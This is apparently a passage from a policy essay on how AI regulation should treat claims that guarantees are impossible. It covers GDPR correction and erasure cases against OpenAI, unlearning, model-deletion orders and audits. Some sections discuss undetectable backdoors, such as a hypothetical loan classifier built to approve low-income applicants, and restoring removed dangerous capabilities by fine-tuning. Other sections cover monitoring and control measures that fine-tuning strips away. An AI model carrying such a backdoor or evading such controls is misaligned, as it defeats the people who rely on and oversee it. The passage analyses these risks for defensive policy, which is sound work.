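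A proof that recovery is slow would need to limit how much progress any allowed attack can make at each step. If the error has to fall by 2 and no step can reduce it by more than 0.001, recovery takes at least 2,000 steps. The limit would have to hold throughout the attack, for whichever equivalent form of the weights allows the fastest recovery and whatever learning rate and training algorithm the attacker chooses. Rosati and colleagues' October paper gives conditions that guarantee fast recovery, but proving that recovery is slow requires a different argument, which the paper leaves open.

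A limit on data is easier to justify than a limit on steps. Suppose the dangerous knowledge consists of 1,000 measurements, each with ten equally likely values, and nothing else helps to predict them. A model trained without them will get about 100 right on average, however its weights are changed, until someone supplies the rest. This protects secrets but not published science, and an attacker who already has the measurements gains little by teaching them to a model. Real capabilities also depend partly on reasoning from ordinary knowledge, which no filter removes. Still, the argument favours controlling access to the data as well as filtering it from training. Maiwald and colleagues suggest this for viral sequences, because their models needed data from a family of viruses to predict that family well.

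Without a proof, the best available evidence is a measurement of how much it costs to restore the capability. Independent teams would attack the model with the strongest known methods, try many learning rates and equivalent forms of the weights, and report the cost of the cheapest success, including the training text. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the cost rises as fast as the models' ability. The result would be an upper limit on the true cost, and it would need a date, because computing gets cheaper and a new attack can suddenly lower the cost.

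## How rules should respond to proved limits and to unsolved problems

Developers have told regulators that they cannot do what the law requires. Critics have used a similar premise to argue that companies should stop deploying large models. Both arguments base what the law should demand on a claim that something is impossible, so they are only as strong as that claim. Unlike a proved limit, a problem that is only hard may be solved with more effort.

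### Impossibility as a defence

ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. The GDPR lets people have false data about themselves corrected or erased, so he asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company refused because it had no way to correct the data. It could filter prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking all information about him. noyb complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

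On this account, OpenAI could have stopped ChatGPT from giving the false date, but only by stopping it from giving any information about Schrems. It could not correct one fact and leave the rest alone. OpenAI offered no proof that such a correction was impossible, and argued instead that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research", which describes an unsolved problem. A court that accepted the defence would be excusing the company from a remedy that was possible but had a serious drawback.

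In a second complaint, noyb (2025) represents Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and number of sons. noyb asks Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until its answers about him are accurate.

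It would be hard to tell whether OpenAI had obeyed such an order. noyb accepts that newer versions of ChatGPT, which search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story, and The Decoder could not reproduce it in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. If a tester asked the fine-tuned model the same question 3,000 times and never got a false accusation, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 0.1% for that exact question. No test can establish that the model will be accurate about Holmen in every conversation, but a regulator could enforce an order to stay below a stated error rate on a stated range of questions.

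In May 2024, the European regulators' task force on ChatGPT took the preliminary view that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the GDPR, because companies have to plan for compliance when they design their processing. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* reports that the task force found OpenAI's transparency measures insufficient to meet the duty of accuracy. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the task force as saying that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when correction is not feasible "due to the technical complexity of ChatGPT". Removing a fact from the weights is no easier than correcting it, so "erasure" here presumably means blocking the output.

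None of these cases has yet produced a ruling on the defence. Ireland's regulator now handles both complaints, which noyb's case pages still listed as pending around the turn of 2026. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT, the only final penalty of its kind in Europe according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds without examining the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains.

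### Impossibility as a reason to stop

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to presume that large models break laws such as the GDPR, even without evidence of a breach. Developers would have to obtain a certificate from a well-funded, independent agency before selling a model, much as makers of aircraft and medicines do. The researchers also ask developers to accept a moratorium on large-scale deployment.

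Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable whether or not the theorems apply, because developers have the data, the weights and the money for testing, and outsiders usually have none of these. The moratorium depends more on the theorems, which support it only weakly. They limit the worst-case error of averages, so they don't establish that a particular model leaks data, or that a model that leaked nothing would be useless.

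A law that requires a certificate should also specify the level of security required. If no accurate model can be secure in the strict sense, requiring a certificate of strict security amounts to a ban, so if the agency would accept something less, the law has to specify how much less. Aviation regulators avoided the same choice by leaving software faults out of their numerical requirement.

### How the law treats impossible duties

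Roman jurists held that nobody is bound to do the impossible. Modern courts accept the principle but apply it narrowly. When an EU country fails to recover an unlawful subsidy, for example, its only defence is that recovery was absolutely impossible. The Court of Justice rejects that defence if the government describes its difficulties but has made no real attempt to get the money back.

The GDPR has an exemption of this kind. A company that obtains someone's data from a third party must normally inform that person, unless doing so "proves impossible" or would take disproportionate effort. Under EU regulators' 2018 guidance on transparency, impossibility is all or nothing, and the company must inform people as soon as the obstacle disappears. Disproportionate effort is a matter of degree, so the company has to weigh the effort against the effect on the people concerned. A company that relies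 on the exemption must protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them.

A developer who scrapes the web can't write to everyone whose name appears there. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) accept that the developer might not have to inform people individually. They describe measures the developer could take in exchange, such as excluding sites that structurally contain certain kinds of data and filtering the collected data. They also cite a 2019 judgment that applied the ban on processing sensitive data to a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning may help a developer who collects sensitive data incidentally, provided the developer takes steps to prevent the collection and spread of such data.

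Other legal duties become stricter as technology improves. The GDPR requires security measures that take account of "the state of the art" and the cost, and the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. Legislators also softened an impossible demand while drafting the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors", but the final law requires this only "to the best extent possible".

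A state-of-the-art duty is realistic, but it gives developers little reason to improve the state of the art, since better methods would raise the standard they must meet. *Technology-forcing* rules are meant to solve this by requiring a result that nobody can yet achieve. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers objected that they could not do it in time. To get a one-year delay under the Act, they had to show that they had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The regulator also had to consider an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences.

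The carmakers got their delay, and Congress later granted more. Most new American cars still had catalytic converters by 1975, and the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and the original figure did not return until the mid-1990s. The law therefore forced carmakers to develop the technology, though the limits took effect years late. It could do so because the obstacles were chemistry and cost, which carmakers could overcome, unlike a law of physics.

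### Matching the rule to the claim

The right response therefore depends on why a guarantee is unavailable.

| Kind of claim | Suitable rule | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit | Regulate the conditions of training and use, or forbid the use | A way to avoid one of the proof's premises |
| Conditional impossibility | The same, with the assumption named in the rule | The assumption fails, or someone builds a detector with a proven error rate |
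| Lower bound | A published decision on how much accuracy to give up | Better measurements of the cost |
| Method-limited impossibility | Require the result and leave the method open | Evidence that no method can achieve the result |
| Empirical difficulty | A target, disclosure of failures and money for research | A fixed date |

### Proved limits

Nobody can tell from a model's weights alone whether its developer trained it on a particular person's data, as Thudi and colleagues argued. A regulator therefore can't verify deletion by requiring developers to hand over the weights. It could instead require them to commit to their training data in advance and to draw training batches using random numbers from an outside source.

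A bank that buys a loan classifier can supply the random numbers for training. It can also add one line of ordinary code that rejects any applicant whose income is too low, whatever the classifier's answer. This makes a backdoor that approves such applicants useless, even though it doesn't detect the backdoor.

Conditions on training have to be in place before training begins, so regulators need to talk to developers early. Ireland's Data Protection Commission runs a scheme for this. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and aimed at influencing a product's design before any processing starts. Because the scheme is voluntary, it won't reach developers who choose not to take part.

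One objection to regulating conditions is that a developer can keep perfect records while training a dangerous model. Liability partly addresses this problem. If the supplier has to pay for every loan approved against the bank's written policy, whatever the reason, the bank doesn't need to prove that a backdoor existed. Checking one approved loan against the policy takes minutes, even though checking every possible application is infeasible. But compensation is a poor remedy for deaths, and a supplier may go bankrupt before it pays.

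Forbidding a use makes sense where a single failure would be intolerable and neither records nor compensation would help. Publishing the weights of a model with a very dangerous capability is the clearest example, because nobody can recall them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose deciding on openness in tiers and publishing only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be reduced. Such a rule would reduce the research and competition that open models bring. It would also achieve little if an equally capable model were already available elsewhere.

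### Limits that rest on an assumption

When a rule relies on a proof that depends on an unproved assumption, the rule should name the assumption. A banking regulator might write that inspecting the weights is not sufficient evidence against backdoors, give the assumed hardness of certain lattice problems as one reason, and ask a panel of cryptographers to review the rule every year. In autumn 2026, AI systems refuted one well-known hardness conjecture and found new attacks on structured lattices within about two months, which supports frequent review.

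The review should check whether a usable detector exists as well as whether the assumption still holds. If someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems, the proof that certain backdoors are undetectable would no longer apply, but the bank would still have no detector and should keep relying on training records until there is one with a known error rate. Conversely, someone could build a good detector for ordinary language models while every assumption holds, because the theorems don't cover those models.

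Lawmakers may reasonably doubt that they can supervise a rule based on the planted clique conjecture, but they already leave similar judgments to technical agencies when they require "secure" encryption. Naming the assumption lets outsiders see when the reason for the rule no longer holds.

### Lower bounds

If protecting privacy necessarily reduces accuracy, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up. When a regulator requires only "appropriate" privacy, the developer makes that decision, usually out of public view.

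The US Census Bureau made this choice in public when it used differential privacy for the 2020 census. It released test versions of the data beforehand, and many users complained that the figures for small areas were too inaccurate. For the data used to redraw electoral districts, the Bureau then raised the total ε from 12.2 in its spring 2021 test version to 19.61 in the final one. At that value the worst-case limit allows the odds to shift by a factor of more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee for any one person is very weak. But because the Bureau was open about the process, critics could see exactly what it had chosen and argue about it.

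For AI models, the choice should vary with the use. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' records could accept a considerable loss of accuracy for a small ε per patient. A general model trained on the web has no clear unit of protection, so a legal limit on ε would mean much less. Whoever sets the figure should also publish how much accuracy each group loses, since private training reduces accuracy most for groups with little data.

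### Proofs about one family of methods

Yu and colleagues' theorem covers only one family of unlearning methods, so regulators should not conclude from it that unlearning is impossible. They also should not require developers to "apply unlearning", because many would comply by using the methods the theorem covers. The rule should specify the required result, for example retrain equivalence within a given tolerance. A developer could then use sharding, replay or full retraining.

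This principle conflicts with the earlier one about records, because a regulator can't tell from the weights whether the result is correct and so has to examine the procedure. A rule can satisfy both principles by letting the developer choose any method that leaves evidence an inspector can check. The drawback is that this excludes some methods that might work well.

### Problems nobody has solved yet

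Most of the problems people call impossible in this field are empirically difficult, such as making a removed capability hard to restore or finding backdoors in language models. For these problems, the Clean Air Act is a better guide than the exemption for impossible duties. A regulator could set a target, require developers to report how far they fall short, fund independent research and fix a date for revising the target.

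*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) offers a way to choose the dates. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling models in use as deployable now, near-term (two to three years), in need of research (five to ten years) or speculative. A legislator could require the first group immediately, set a date for the second and fund work on the rest. The ratings also show why a target has to specify the attacker. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning removes any controls inside the model.

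Pressure from regulators changes what AI companies do. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Ireland's regulator got Meta to delay training on European users' posts by almost a year, and Meta resumed its plans with output filtering and better ways for users to object. But the companies already knew how to do all of these things. The ban did not make ChatGPT accurate about individuals, as Schrems found a year later.

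A target can also do harm if it measures the wrong thing. If the law had required models to withstand 10,000 steps of retraining, a developer could have passed by testing its model against an attack with a low learning rate. Targets for tamper resistance should therefore refer to the known attack that requires the fewest resources, and the developer should have to publish any attack it later learns of that requires fewer.

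### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when a company has processed it unlawfully. It contains exceptions, such as for freedom of expression, but no general exception for when erasure takes a lot of effort. If a model has memorised Anna's data and she has a valid claim, the developer can't simply reply that unlearning doesn't work. It can still retrain the model without her data, and its real objection is the cost of doing so.

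The EU is considering a rule on sensitive data, such as health records, that takes into account the effort needed to remove it. The European Commission's proposed Article 9(5), which CED (2026) reproduces, first requires developers to avoid collecting such data for AI. If they find some in a dataset or a model, they must remove it. If removal takes disproportionate effort, they must instead protect the data from being used in outputs or reaching third parties. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission had memorised data in mind and gave the example of removal that would require "re-engineering" the model.

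EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position, which is not yet law, keeps the duty to remove the data or else protect it, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

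EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would allow sensitive data to remain in AI systems. That is true, because the fallback is to suppress the data rather than remove it. This fallback is still more honest than a duty to remove everything at once, which developers would probably claim to meet by using methods that don't work. The think tank CERRE suggests in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that the duties to avoid, remove and protect should apply throughout a model's life.

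The proposal's main weakness is that its exception for "disproportionate effort" has no time limit. Retraining a large model for one person may well be disproportionate today, but the developer will probably train a successor within a year or so anyway, and leaving Anna's pages out of that run would take almost no extra work. The law could allow suppression in the meantime and require removal at the next full training run. This requirement would have to cover successors that start from the old weights or are trained on the old model's answers, because both can inherit what the old model memorised.

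The fallback also fits badly with open-weight models, because a developer can't filter the outputs of copies on other people's computers. If the developer knows that a model has memorised someone's medical history, publishing the weights would arguably make that history available to third parties, which the proposed text forbids. On that reading, the developer would have to remove the data before releasing the model.

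### Orders to delete whole models

US regulators have avoided the problem of unlearning by ordering companies to destroy the model. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to destroy any algorithms derived even partly from that data.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of customers who closed their accounts but kept them instead, and it had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required it to delete the photos and the models built with them, and to confirm this in a sworn statement within 90 days. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid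 had to delete images and the models derived from them, and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

These orders suit the proved limits well because nobody has to work out which weights came from which photo, or test whether a model has forgotten something. An inspector can't be sure that the company destroyed every copy, but the same is true of paper files, and a false sworn statement is a crime. The orders also remove the profit from unlawful collection. Unlearning would leave the company some of that profit if the model kept skills it had learned from the data.

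Destroying a model can be out of proportion to the violation. A small app can bear the loss of a face recognition model, but a leading language model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and have millions of users, while the unlawful data may be a tiny fraction of its training data. A regulator would hesitate to order its destruction, and developers know that. An order also cannot recall a model whose weights are already public.

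A better order would let the company keep whatever it can prove the data did not affect. A developer that had trained in shards, or kept full logs and checkpoints, would lose only the affected part of its work, while one that had done neither would lose the whole model. Companies would then have a financial reason to build models from which they can actually delete data.

### What an auditor can certify

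Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. How useful those audits are will depend on what the auditors attest to.

| Statement | Can an auditor certify it? |
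|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests it described and got the results it reported | Yes, from logs and by repeating a random sample |
| The model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests | Yes, with 95% confidence, after about 30,000 clean tests that resemble real use |
| Training met a stated ε for each sequence of text | Yes, with access to the code, the random numbers and the training log |
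| Restoring a removed capability costs more than $1 million | No, only that particular attacks costing up to that amount failed |
| The weights contain no backdoor | No, for a large language model |
| Nobody can extract any person's data | No, unless private training protected whole people |

Financial auditors work within similar limits. Under international standards, they give "reasonable assurance" that accounts contain no serious misstatement, which means a high but not absolute level of assurance. An AI auditor could state its opinion in the same way, along with the access it had, the attackers it considered and the date. If the law or the public expected a certificate that a model is safe, honest auditors would have to refuse, and less careful ones would get the work.

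Even a modest audit that relies on no theorem can be valuable. Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed on its feedback platforms for about eleven months, and an outsider who compared the company's list of safeguards with its actual systems might have noticed sooner. Developers replace models within months, so annual audits will be more useful if auditors examine how a developer tests and releases every model than if they examine one model in depth. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. Having a public body assign auditors could reduce that incentive.

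### Two opposite errors

Rules that treat a hard problem as impossible excuse developers too early. If regulators had accepted in 1970 that cars could not be made much cleaner, carmakers would have had less reason to develop the catalytic converter. Checking a neural network's behaviour over a whole region of inputs is intractable in the worst case, yet Katz and colleagues did it for a collision-avoidance system. In the noyb cases, a ruling that correction is impossible would remove much of the legal pressure to find a method.

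The opposite error is to treat a proved limit as a task that engineers will finish if the law requires it. For example, a rule might require every purchased network to come with a certificate that it has no hidden behaviour. Sellers would either leave the market or sign something they could not know to be true. A false certificate can be worse than none, because a bank that relies on it may drop the income check that would have protected it.

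To guard against both errors, anyone who claims something is impossible should have to state exactly what cannot be done, by whom, and under what assumptions. The Clean Air Act's procedure is a good model because it put the burden on the applicant and brought in independent scientists. Under a similar procedure, OpenAI would have had to explain whether correcting Schrems's birthday was impossible by any method or only by the methods it had tried. Anyone who proposes a certificate should have to answer the same questions and describe the evidence that would allow an honest auditor to sign it.

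When experts disagree about whether a guarantee is provably impossible or the problem is only unsolved, the regulator can treat it as unsolved and set a date for review. Until then, the regulator can forbid anyone to rely on the guarantee where a failure could not be reversed. This ban delays some uses unnecessarily if the problem turns out to be soluble, but it guards against irreversible failures if the guarantee turns out to be impossible.
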